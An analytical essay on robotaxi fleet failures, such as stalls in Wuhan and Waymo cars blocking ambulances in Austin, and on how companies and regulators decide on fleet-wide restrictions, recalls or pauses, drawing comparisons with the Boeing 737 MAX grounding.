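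The protocol was unsuitable for a ring road, where some of the cars were stopped in a middle lane with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026) wrote in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos showed other vehicles running into the back of stalled cars and that some passengers waited for hours.

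In San Francisco, nearly all the cars could drive on once remote staff answered them or the traffic cleared. The Wuhan cars apparently needed somebody to come to them, and a queue for recovery crews moves much more slowly than one for remote staff. In a hypothetical case with 100 cars, 20 crews and 30 minutes per car, including travel, the last car would wait two and a half hours. Delays of that kind make the passengers' accounts easy to believe.

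China then suspended new licences for driverless cars, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also covered Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide. Regulators had a better reason to include them if the fault was a dependence on a central server, which the competitors' cars might share, than if it was in Baidu's own software.

### An ambulance in Austin

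At 1:58 a.m. on March 1, 2026, Austin's emergency services received the first call about a mass shooting on West Sixth Street. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, described the incident at a city hearing in April, The Austin Chronicle reported.

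Waymo said someone had ordered the car after the shooting. On its way to the pickup, the car came to a blocked road, began a U-turn, and "briefly yielded" when another ambulance appeared, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. Stopping for an ambulance is normally correct, but a car that stops halfway through a U-turn is left standing across the street. According to Natario (2026), *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*, the car blocked the road for more than a minute, and an officer got in and told Waymo's operator that it had to move.

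Waymo's account also suggests why robotaxis turn up at such scenes. People order them to get away from danger, and the cars come unless the company has blocked pickups nearby.

City officials said the blockage on Nueces Street hadn't affected patient care, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported no significant effect on the response. It isn't clear whether those statements also cover the blockage that followed at Sixth and Guadalupe. Firefighters who had set up a corridor for ambulances found four or five Waymo cars lined up at that intersection, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after the responders reached remote assistance.

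The city expects companies to put a geofence, a virtual boundary that their cars may not cross, about 1,000 feet around a major emergency scene. Patterson said Waymo's was significantly smaller that night, and it was also set up late. A company can only exclude an area once it knows about the emergency, and most of the ambulances arrive in the first minutes.

When a self-driving car won't move, San Francisco firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive. Of Waymo's remote staff, only the US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Following this procedure takes a trained responder away from the emergency. In June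 2026, a police officer had to move a Waymo car out of the way of crews heading for a gas explosion at an apartment building, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars by December 2025. Both the company and San Francisco officials now agree that too much of the work of clearing the road falls to first responders.

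Some cars also get in the way because they keep moving. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes another Waymo car, in California, that tried to pass a Highway Patrol car weaving across the freeway to hold traffic back. A rule that made every car stop sooner would help in these cases but would make the blockage at Sixth and Guadalupe worse.

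It is hard to say how common such interference is. Austin's public dashboard lists 248 incidents with driverless cars since 2023, but these include collisions and near misses, and nobody verifies them independently. Human drivers block ambulances too, but Austin's police say the problem is easier to sort out when there is a person at the wheel, who usually understands a shout. Officers have learned to knock on the window of an empty car so that the car calls for support.

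### NHTSA's letter and the companies' answers

On July 8, 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. But Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) interpreted the letter as aimed at Waymo, which then ran driverless cars in 11 American cities.

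Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. A company therefore can't answer that its cars worked as designed, because the complaint is about the design. He also rejected the usual excuse that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. But he did not call the behaviour a safety defect, which would have suggested a recall, and he set no penalty. He gave no count of incidents and no rate per emergency, so the letter is good evidence of what NHTSA believed but much weaker evidence of how large the problem was.

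He asked the companies to present their solutions at meetings by the end of July. No public account of those meetings seems to exist. Zoox reported its recall over smoke to NHTSA on the day of the letter, though it had decided on the recall the day before. Later in July, Waymo said that it supported a federal framework for how companies and emergency services work together, and that its protocols and training for responders were already central to its operation, according to La Opinión's *Waymo se enfrenta a una nueva ola de críticas* (2026). That answer covers coordination, but not when a Waymo car will reliably follow a firefighter's hand signal, the problem at Sixth and Guadalupe. Waymo's software update for hand signals reached the whole fleet only in November.

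NHTSA followed up on July 30 by asking for comments on new guidance about emergency responders, remote assistance, and other subjects, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). In the same package, it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years.

### Getting a fleet off the road

The stalls in San Francisco and Wuhan are also relevant to what a company should do when it suspects a serious fault in all its cars. If the company makes them all stop immediately, wherever they are, it will cause a stall like the one in Wuhan.

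Suspending a taxi service doesn't by itself clear its cars from the streets. Waymo suspended rides in San Francisco at 5:55 p.m., but the city received most of its reports of stuck cars over the next two hours, and dispatchers kept calling the hotline until about eight. This doesn't prove that the suspension made matters worse, because a backlog already existed and people often report a stuck car some time after it stops. But the cars still had to go somewhere, and many presumably had to cross more dark signals to get there.

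Waymo had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The waves are necessary because each depot has limited space and entrance capacity. If all the depots together can take in 10 cars a minute, 829 cars need about 83 minutes. Cars that arrive faster than that queue in the street outside. In December, some of Waymo's facilities also had no power.

Driving back to the depot exposes people to the suspected fault for a little longer, and how much that matters depends on the fault. Suppose 1,000 cars are on average five miles from a depot, so they drive 5,000 miles in total. If the fault causes a dangerous error once per million miles, the chance of another one on the way is about 0.5%, and that risk is worth taking to keep 1,000 stopped cars out of the traffic lanes. If it causes an error once per 1,000 miles, the company should expect about five, so the cars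 should park at the nearest safe kerb instead. Stopping in the lane makes sense when any movement is dangerous, such as when the brakes are failing or a person is under the car.

A pause also needs an exception for emergency scenes, because even a safely parked car may be in front of a fire station or on an evacuation route. California now expects cars to leave a geofenced area within two minutes, according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, and a car that has shut down for safety reasons can't do that without help. So the company would have to keep enough remote staff and recovery crews on duty throughout the pause, while the cars earn nothing.

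SFMTA asked California's regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, and to test those plans with the city, on real roads if necessary. A rehearsal on a quiet Sunday morning would at least show how many cars the depots can take in per minute.

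## Why one car's error is evidence about the whole fleet

Pausing a fleet causes trouble of its own, and even a small restriction costs something. A company that takes either step after one car's mistake is assuming a good deal about its other cars. The argument for a fleet-wide response has four premises:

- The other cars share the software that erred.
- The situation will come up again somewhere in the fleet.
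- The company can act on all the cars at once.
- Acting costs less than the expected harm.

The argument holds only if all four are true. For example, if one car made an error because its lens was cracked, Waymo would gain nothing by stopping the other 4,487.

### Does the whole fleet share the cause?

The cars in a fleet run nearly the same software, but the software may not have caused the error. A misaligned camera can give working software bad data. The stored map can be wrong on one street, as Cruise's was in October 2023. A single release may have introduced the fault, as happened with Cruise's bus-tracking fault in January 2023. Some errors are also partly chance, because a tiny difference in timing would have changed the result.

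| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Cars that need a response |
|---|---|---|
| One car's sensor | Its readings differ from other cars' readings at the same spot, and the software drives correctly on good data | That car |
| An error in the map | Several cars go wrong at one place and nowhere else | Every car, but only at that place |
| One software release | The previous release handles the same recording correctly | Cars running the new release |
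| A weakness in every release | Old and new releases all go wrong, in this scene and in similar ones | All of them |
| Chance | The software usually copes when engineers repeat the scene with small variations | All of them, with less urgency |

Engineers get most of this evidence by replaying the event and changing one thing at a time. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on finding faults in self-driving heavy vehicles, describes a tool called ROCAS that re-runs a scenario in simulation while varying the software and the physical conditions. A replay becomes less reliable once the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, because engineers then have to guess how other road users would have reacted.

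The paper also cites an analysis of 221 bugs in robot software, in which failures often involved several communicating components even when the repair changed only one file. An error may well have one cause in the individual car and another in the software the whole fleet shares. For example, a car might run a red light because there is mud on its camera and because the software in every car relies on images from a muddy camera.

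The other cars are also at risk when an error happens by chance. If the software goes wrong in 3 of 1,000 replays of a scene, every car running it has a 0.3% chance of making that error there, and luck determines only which car makes it first.

The quickest evidence that an error affects the whole fleet is often a similar failure in a second car. In a recall chronology published by NHTSA, Zoox reported that one of its test cars, with a safety driver aboard, braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist in Las Vegas on April 24, 2024, and a motorcycle accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later, a motorcycle hit the back of another Zoox test car in San Francisco. Two such crashes are hard to blame on one car's sensor or one city's map, though a motorcycle riding between lanes can also hit a car that is driving correctly. The evidence is much stronger when seven Waymo cars make the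 same error on one day.

Even quite different vehicles can share a fault. In 2025, Zoox's software sometimes made its vehicles cross lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. The resulting recall covered 332 vehicles, including the company's driverless robotaxis and the converted cars it tests with a driver, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*.

### Common-cause failure

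Safety engineers usually protect a machine against a broken part by giving it a spare. Suppose a car has two computers, each of which fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both computers fail on the same trip once in a million trips. But if 5% of the failures come from a software fault that stops both computers, they fail together about once in 20,000 trips, or about 50 times as often. Engineers therefore treat these common-cause failures separately from independent ones.

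The same reasoning applies to a fleet. Let p be the chance that a given car is in trouble on a given day, N the number of cars, and ρ the correlation between any two of them. Then

variance of the share of cars in trouble = p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As the fleet grows, the term divided by N shrinks towards zero, but ρ does not. With 5,000 cars and p at one in 1,000, an average of five cars are in trouble each day. If the cars are independent, the standard deviation is about two cars. A correlation (ρ) of only 0.01 raises it to 16, mostly because of occasional very bad days.

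*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a similar result for fleets of AI agents in finance: adding more agents does not average out the risk from a fault in their shared model. It also shows that agents running different models can still face a shared risk if the way they respond to one another varies with their surroundings. Robotaxis from rival companies could have this problem in a power cut, when each company's stopped cars block the others'.

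One car's error is most useful as a warning when the cars in a fleet share a fault but meet its trigger at different times. A power cut reaches hundreds of cars within minutes, so the first stalled car gives a robotaxi company almost no warning. Fires, by contrast, are scattered across a city and across the year. Every Zoox car had the same weakness around smoke, but the others had not yet driven into a fire scene, so the company had time to act before they did.

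### Algorithmic monoculture

Outside engineering, researchers have studied shared software mostly in hiring. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, they call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming. If every field in a region contains the same crop, one disease can destroy the whole harvest.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected shock, such as a disease in a crop. When several employers screen candidates with the same algorithm, their choices as a group can be worse than if they had used separate methods, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for each employer alone. This result is about employers choosing among the same candidates, so it doesn't transfer directly to cars.

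The concern about repeated errors applies better to self-driving cars. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) warns that shared models can expose the same people to consistent errors. Koopman's example of people in yellow clothing shows how this could happen on the road. If one robotaxi has trouble detecting a road worker in a yellow jacket, so will every other robotaxi using the same model that passes the site that day. Human drivers make mistakes there too, but the driver behind an inattentive one is usually paying attention.

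*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture in hiring is less harmful than its critics suppose. It also mentions that faults such as discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on a single algorithm. This seems even more true of robotaxis, because a company that finds a fault in its shared software can repair every car. Human taxi drivers have different bad habits, so no single fix would correct them all.

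A company could also run different software on different cars. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. If each of two such models ran on half the fleet, a blind spot in one would affect only half the cars. But the company would have two sets of blind spots to find, and its average error rate would be no lower. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one, which can do at least as well as using them separately, though they doubt whether this is practical.

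Cars from different companies can also share the same faults. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes evidence that separate systems fail the same people when they are built from common pre-trained components. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) noted that NHTSA addressed its complaint about interference with first responders to self-driving car companies in general. Rival companies may have made similar choices in training their software, or emergency scenes may be hard for any ADS. Either way, one company's error gives its competitors a reason to test their own cars.

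### Will it happen again?

Suppose a fleet has driven M miles and made a certain error once. The obvious estimate is that the error happens once per M miles. If errors occur independently at a constant rate, and λ is the true average number per M miles, the chance of exactly k errors in M miles is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

This formula gives a 95% interval for λ. At the lower end, the chance of at least one error is 2.5%, so 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 and λ is about 0.025. At the upper end, the chance of one error or none is 2.5%, so e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025 and λ is about 5.6. The upper end is about 220 times the lower end.

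| True average per M miles | Chance of a repeat in the next M miles | Chance in the next M/10 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 5.6 | 99.6% | 43% |

So one error is enough to make a repeat a serious possibility, but it is very weak evidence of how soon to expect one. The 63% figure is also slightly too high because it is calculated as if the central estimate were exact. If M is the distance the fleet had driven when the first error occurred, the distance from that error to the next is as likely to be shorter than M as longer, whatever the true error rate. By that reasoning, the chance of a repeat within another M miles is 50%.

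The method gives a rough idea of the risk during Zoox's investigation of its smoke incident. The recalled software had been on the road for 58 days when the car entered the fire scene. Zoox decided on a recall 17 days later and then, according to NHTSA, strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires. If the fleet drove about the same distance every day, the chance of a repeat during those 17 days was 1 − e^(−17/58), or about 25%. The 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 80%. Zoox said the June event was its only one, so the error did not recur in that time. The risk was lower if Zoox's earlier software had the same weakness, because the fleet had then driven further before this error.

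It may also be better to count the smoky fire scenes the cars had encountered than the miles they had driven. If they had encountered 100 and made an error at one, the 95% interval for the error rate per scene is about 0.03% to 5.4%. If the June fire was the only one, the interval is 2.5% to 100%. Zoox's report doesn't give the number of smoky scenes its cars had handled correctly, which would have been more informative than the count of errors.

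A stronger objection to the 63% estimate comes from Koopman's heavy tail. In his example of 100,000 kinds of hazard, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, nearly every kind that a fleet meets in a billion miles appears only once. For each of these, the simple estimate gives a 63% chance of a repeat in the next billion miles, but the true chance is 1%. The company would rush to fix hundreds of hazards that were unlikely to recur in that distance, and the next surprise would almost always be a different kind of hazard.

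How much an event matters therefore depends on what counts as the same event. A Zoox car may never again encounter that particular fire, with that wind and no cones, but it will surely encounter other emergency scenes that it can barely see into. A broader category makes a repeat more likely but a complete repair harder, so the company has to find the broadest category that a single software change would fix.

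Experience with other software suggests that failures often recur. *FAIL* (2024), a study that used language models to analyse news reports of software failures, classed 85% of the incidents as recurring, and in 77% similar failures recurred within the same organisation. But journalists are more likely to report a failure that keeps happening, and only 15% of the incidents involved systems that control physical equipment, so these figures are at best a rough guide to how often robotaxi failures recur.

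### Can the company act in time, and is it worth it?

A robotaxi company can update every car in its fleet wirelessly. After its driveway crash on April 8, 2025, Zoox appears to have replaced the faulty software by April 17, based on the cut-off date in the recall report published by NHTSA. Airlines and ordinary carmakers can rarely fix a fault that fast.

Even when a company can reach its cars, it still has to work out what to change. Finding the cause may take weeks, and until then the company can only limit where the cars drive or stop them. An early measure may also fail. After the hard-braking crash in Las Vegas in April 2024, Zoox put an interim measure in place the next day, but the San Francisco crash happened three days after that.

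Whether acting is worthwhile depends on everything so far. If q is the probability that the cars share the cause, r the expected number of repeats before a permanent fix, s the share of repeats that the measure would prevent, and H the harm from each one, then the company should act when

cost of the measure < q × r × s × H

If, for illustration, q = 0.8, r = 0.3, s = 0.9 and H = $1 million, the measure is worth up to $216,000. But if r is estimated from a single event, the 95% interval for that value runs from about $5,000 to $1.2 million. Telling cars to avoid streets with a reported fire might cost less than $5,000. If so, the company doesn't need a better estimate of the rate. Stopping the whole fleet for a month could easily cost more than $1.2 million, and in that case one harmless event doesn't justify it. Many measures have costs between these limits. A fleet-wide stop can also lead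 to deaths if passengers switch to more dangerous cars.

### One driver's licence

When a person drives into a fire scene, the police may fine them and the state may suspend their licence, but other drivers keep theirs. One reason is that the cause is often personal, such as drink, tiredness or bad eyesight. Another is that we already know a lot about human drivers. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so one more error barely changes the estimate of how often people make them. A new software release may have driven only a few million miles, so a single error changes the estimate of its error rate much more.

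The software is the closest equivalent of a human driver. On that view, the whole fleet has one driver, and a fleet-wide response is like action against that driver's licence. I see no good reason to exempt the other cars because they are physically separate.

Treating the fleet as one driver also means that this driver covers far more miles than any person. At a rate of one error per 4 million miles, Waymo's fleet would make one error a week, but a person who drives 13,500 miles a year would take nearly 300 years to make one. Few people would take away a licence for one harmless mistake in that time. The comparison with licensing is therefore a good reason to apply a response to every car, but it gives little support for a severe penalty.

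Humans share systematic errors too. When a robotaxi illegally passed a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026, three human drivers did the same. Nearly everybody reacts slowly to the unexpected and drives worse when tired. Governments respond with rules such as speed limits and alcohol limits, which apply even to drivers who have never had a crash. But they usually wait for evidence from thousands of crashes, partly because two people in the same situation often act differently, whereas two cars with the same software and data will do nearly the same thing.

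### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a good test of the argument, because all aircraft of one model share a design and regulators can ground them all. On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX had a program called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS could act on a single sensor's reading, and the reading it used on the Lion Air plane was wrong by 21 degrees.

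Every MAX had software that would respond to a bad sensor in the same way, so the problem went beyond this plane's refurbished sensor, which a repair firm had calibrated badly, and its pilots' failure to stop the nose-down movements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had already concluded by the time of its first order to airlines that MCAS needed a design change, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*.

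That order was an emergency directive, which FlightGlobal dates to November 7. It warned of a possible "impact with terrain" and referred crews to existing procedures, according to a background memo for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2019). The FAA had removed a reference to MCAS from its draft, so pilots still didn't learn the program's name from it. The planes kept flying, and in late November a Boeing official told American Airlines' pilots' union that the software fix might take about six weeks.

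In December, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 planes would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. But in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA.

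The FAA's forecast and the simple single-event estimate give very different risks for the months after the crash. In the 17 months before the crash, the fleet had grown to about 240 planes and flown roughly 170 plane-years, if it grew steadily. Over the next 132 days, it grew to 387 planes and added about 113 plane-years.

| Method | Chance of another crash in those 132 days |
|---|---|
| FAA forecast, spread evenly over 4,800 planes and 30 years | about 1% |
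| One crash in 170 plane-years | about 49% (95% interval 2% to 98%) |

The FAA had good reason to expect an engineering analysis to be more informative than a single event. But its forecast depended on the share of pilots it assumed would fail to respond. If that share had been one in ten instead of one in a hundred, the forecast would have been ten times as high.

In February 2019, the FAA's head of aviation safety described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". On March 10, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people. By March 12, China, Britain, France and several other countries had grounded the model. The Independent reported that some FAA engineers in Seattle also recommended grounding it because the two accidents looked alike. One of them drafted an estimate on March 12 that put the risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline,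 according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. An official said the estimate implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The simple count, now two crashes in about 283 plane-years, gives a 36% chance over the same period.

AVweb reported that the FAA didn't complete that analysis and that its officials said they were waiting for more detailed data. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after flight traces and wreckage linked the two crashes. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists seven safety issues found during the later work. The grounding lasted 20 months, far longer than the six weeks estimated for the repair.

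The second crash was strong evidence that the planes shared a fault. The FAA already had most of that evidence in November, but it lacked a realistic estimate of how soon the fault would cause another fatal crash. The case doesn't prove that regulators should ground a model after every crash, since people remember the MAX because a second crash followed. A plane crash can also kill hundreds of people, while nobody was hurt when the Zoox car entered the smoke. The FAA did act after one event in January 2024, when a MAX 9 lost a door plug in flight. The next day it grounded the MAX 9s with the same kind of plug, and the grounding lasted 20 days.

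The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review ordered by Congress, found that the FAA's guidance compared only a single best estimate with its safety limit and ignored the range around that estimate. When the range crosses the limit, the review panel suggested collecting more data or giving more weight to other safeguards, such as a backup. The FAA declined to discuss its 2018 analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

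After one robotaxi error, the range will nearly always extend to both sides, so whether there is a backup deserves a lot of weight. On the 737 MAX, the backup was two pilots who had never heard of MCAS. An empty robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, and if it doesn't recognise smoke, it may not ask remote staff for help.

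## Software changes, restrictions and pauses: the forms of a fleet-wide response

A company responding across its whole fleet can change the software, restrict where and when the cars drive, pause part of the service, or stop every car. The less disruptive measures generally require the company to know more about the fault. A company can stop all its cars while its engineers are still trying to understand a driving error, which they must do before they can fix it.

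### What each response can do

An urgent software change, or hotfix, is a repair that a company releases outside its normal schedule. It is the only measure that can remove the weakness and still let the cars drive everywhere they drove before. But it takes the most work, because engineers have to find the cause, fix it, and check that the fix hasn't made the cars worse at something else.

If a recent release introduced the fault, the company may be able to go back to the previous one without knowing exactly what is wrong. In the school-bus recall report that NHTSA published, Waymo said its cars began driving on too early only with the August 20, 2025 release. Going back to the previous release might have worked, though it would have brought back any problems the August release had solved. Waymo didn't say whether it had considered this.

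To use a scope restriction, a company has to know when and where the software goes wrong and be able to predict those conditions, but it doesn't need to know why the software goes wrong. Suppose a company bars its cars from flood-prone fast roads whenever heavy rain is forecast, which happens on 20 days a year. The roads flood on four days a year, one of them without a forecast. The rule keeps the cars away on three of the four days when the roads flood, and on 17 days when they don't.

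In its flood recall, Waymo treated operating restrictions as part of the product. NHTSA's copy of the recall report defines the recalled equipment as Waymo's automated driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". Those changes were tighter weather limits and new maps, so the cars no longer counted as the recalled version even before Waymo had a software repair.

A restriction can also apply at certain times of day. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were loading and unloading, according to The Robot Report. If that took two hours each morning and two each afternoon on 180 school days, the cars would lose 720 hours, or about 8% of the year. The share of rides lost would probably be higher, since many people travel at those times.

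A service pause takes the cars off a whole class of road, or out of a city, in all conditions. The difference between a pause and a restriction is blurry in practice, and Waymo called its spring 2026 freeway halt "freeway driving restrictions". A pause is useful when a company knows roughly where a fault appears but can't predict it more precisely. It doesn't help if the same fault also appears elsewhere. For example, taking cars off freeways keeps them away from freeway roadworks, but city streets have cones and closed lanes too.

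After the San Antonio flood, Waymo tightened the restrictions on its whole fleet and paused service in the city. By about May 12, it had resumed driverless operation there but not customer rides, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). According to Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3791 robotaxis* (2026), the rides were expected to return that same week. Resuming with empty cars was sensible because it let Waymo try out its new weather procedures before carrying passengers again.

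A full stop is the only measure that works when the company has no idea what caused the error. One drawback is that the cars no longer encounter fires or officers directing traffic, so engineers get no new evidence from the fleet and have to rely on old recordings, simulation and test drives to decide when it can return to the road. A company that stops everything should therefore decide early what evidence would be enough to restart.

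### Safety committees at Waymo and Zoox

According to Waymo's recall reports, its Field Safety Committee restricts driving and approves urgent software changes, and its Safety Board decides whether to file a recall.

The committee can act within a day. It met on May 19, 2026, the day after seven cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. The board reviewed the matter on June 1 and asked for more information about how the cars behaved around construction zones. On June 8 it decided on a recall, according to NHTSA's copy of the report.

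Deciding on restrictions separately from recalls lets a company act quickly. A recall decision starts the legal deadline of five working days for telling NHTSA and commits the company to the view that its product has a safety defect. A restriction does neither, and the company can lift it the following week if it turns out to be unnecessary, so the restriction should not wait for a decision on a recall. The drawback of separating the decisions is that, once the cars are off the freeway, the company is under less pressure to settle whether the software has a defect.

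In the school-bus case, the committee approved a hotfix on October 30, 2025, and ordered an analysis of the behaviour's relative danger. The board met on December 2 and considered, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but still decided on a recall. The comparison with human drivers helps show how urgent a fault is, but it is less relevant to whether a fault exists, particularly one that appeared with a single release.

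Zoox mentions only one body, its Safety Committee, in the smoke recall report. The company told NHTSA about the event on June 25, five days after it happened, as required by the exemption programme that covers its cars. (Zoox needs an exemption because its robotaxis don't meet some federal rules written for cars with human drivers.) It then discussed the severity, frequency and causes with the regulator into early July. The committee decided on a recall on July 7, and Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires only after that, according to NHTSA's copy of the report.

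Zoox didn't explain why it waited for the recall decision to adopt the stronger measures. Those measures didn't depend on the new software, which came a week later. The company had acted faster after its hard-braking crash of April 2024, when it introduced an interim measure within a day. It may have taken informal precautions in June that it left out of the report. If it didn't, the cars drove for at least 17 days without a protection that would have been fairly easy to add.

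Neither company says in these reports who sits on its committees, how they vote, or how much evidence they need. Outsiders can see when the companies acted, but usually not why they chose one measure over another.

### How long each step took

The dates below come from the recall reports, except those for hand signals, which come from AutoSpies and The Straits Times articles about Waymo's filing. Day counts start from the first known event.

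| Fault | First known event | First restriction | Recall decision | Remedy on all cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, smoke | June 20, 2026 | After the July 7 decision | July 7 (day 17) | July 15 (day 25) |
| Waymo, floodwater | April 20, 2026 | April 20 (day 0) | April 24 (day 4) | Still in development in May |
| Waymo, construction zones | April 11, 2026 | April 20 or later (day 9 or later) | June 8 (day 58) | June 29 (day 79) |
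| Waymo, school buses | September 22, 2025 | None reported | December 2 (day 71) | November 17 (day 56) |
| Waymo, hand signals | May 8, 2026 | None reported | Date not reported; filed November 19 (day 195) | November 6 (day 182) |

The last column gives the date when the company had finished installing its remedy, whether or not the remedy worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update had failed.

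Waymo restricted every affected car on the same day that one empty car drove into floodwater. It could act this quickly on a single event because it already had weather limits and maps, and only had to tighten them. The permanent repair took much longer. Waymo was to describe it in an amended report, which doesn't seem to have appeared.

Waymo imposed a restriction after one deep-water event, but apparently not after the first construction-zone event. On April 11, a car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix. The Field Safety Committee did not begin meeting about the subject until April 20, after five more such events on April 19. Perhaps the first event looked like a mistake about one closed ramp, whereas the danger of deep water was obvious.

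The first freeway restriction also ended too early or covered too little. The committee kept it in place until Waymo took measures to improve the cars' awareness of freeway closures and their response to them. The seven Bay Area events came a month after the first of those meetings. The second time, the committee set a stricter condition for lifting the restriction, requiring Waymo to identify and address the root causes. Freeway service began to return on June 25, 37 days later.

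Nobody should read the day counts as the time a company spent knowingly running faulty software. Waymo's own monitoring picked up the school-bus event of September 22, but only later did the company recognise it as the first of a series. In October, its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often and traced the cause. The 56 days up to the completed repair break down like this:

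- 38 days from the first known event to the decision to release a hotfix
- 6 days to the start of the rollout, including final testing
- 12 days to reach all 3,067 cars

So even if Waymo could have updated every car in an instant, it would have saved less than a quarter of the time.

The gradual rollout did leave the fault in some cars for longer. Police issued 12 citations for it between September 25 and November 14, or about one every four days. If the update reached the cars at an even pace over 12 days, the delay was equivalent to running the whole fleet on the old software for another six days. At the earlier rate, that would mean one or two more citations, and the last of the 12 did come during the rollout. Waymo accepted that risk in return for the protection of a staggered release. Zoox updated its 105 cars on the road in a single day, but a small fleet has much less to gain from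 a staggered rollout.

Two rows have no restriction, possibly for different reasons. School buses run on a timetable, so Waymo could have kept its cars off the road at those hours, as the Austin district asked. A police officer may start directing traffic at any intersection after a crash or a power cut, and maps and forecasts give little warning of this. Waymo could have made its cars wait for remote assistance whenever a person was directing traffic, but this would have lengthened the queue for staff when demand was highest.

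When no restriction fits, a company must choose between driving with the fault and stopping the fleet until it has a repair. Waymo kept driving for the 182 days between the hand-signal crash and the completed repair, which comes to about 104 million miles at 4 million miles a week. One low-speed collision without reported injuries surely didn't justify six months without service, but it was reason enough to look hard for an intermediate measure. The published accounts mention no such measure before the updates began in mid-September.

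A recall can come at different points in this sequence. Waymo decided on the flood recall when it had no permanent remedy, and on the construction-zone recall eight days before the first cars received new software. It decided on the school-bus recall 15 days after the last car was updated, and the hand-signal filing came 13 days after.

### Uber in 2018 and Zoox in April 2025

Two earlier companies each halted their whole fleet after a single crash. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel who was supposed to watch the road. Uber halted its tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. Eight days after the crash, Arizona suspended the company's permission to test there.

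Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, nine months after the crash, in effect replacing a full pause with a very tight scope restriction. It began with two employees in each car, on a short route at low speed, and avoided darkness and wet weather.

The stop was easy to defend. A person had died, and the US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Uber's system made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, a weakness shared by every car running it. The operator at the wheel had also been inattentive, which a software change alone could not have fixed. Because these were test cars, Uber could stop them without taking a transport service away from anyone.

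Zoox paused all driverless operations after its crash in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025. It identified the bad prediction, updated its software within about nine days, and had cars back on the road by early May, when it announced the recall. The crash was much less serious than Uber's, but Zoox had no clear explanation at first. It also had little to lose from a pause, because it had not yet opened its robotaxi service to the public.

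After the smoke event in June 2026, Zoox reported no pause. That seems reasonable, since the empty car hit nothing and the trigger, heavy smoke around an active fire, was much easier to describe. When a company knows the trigger that well, a prompt restriction can usually provide most of the benefit of a pause.

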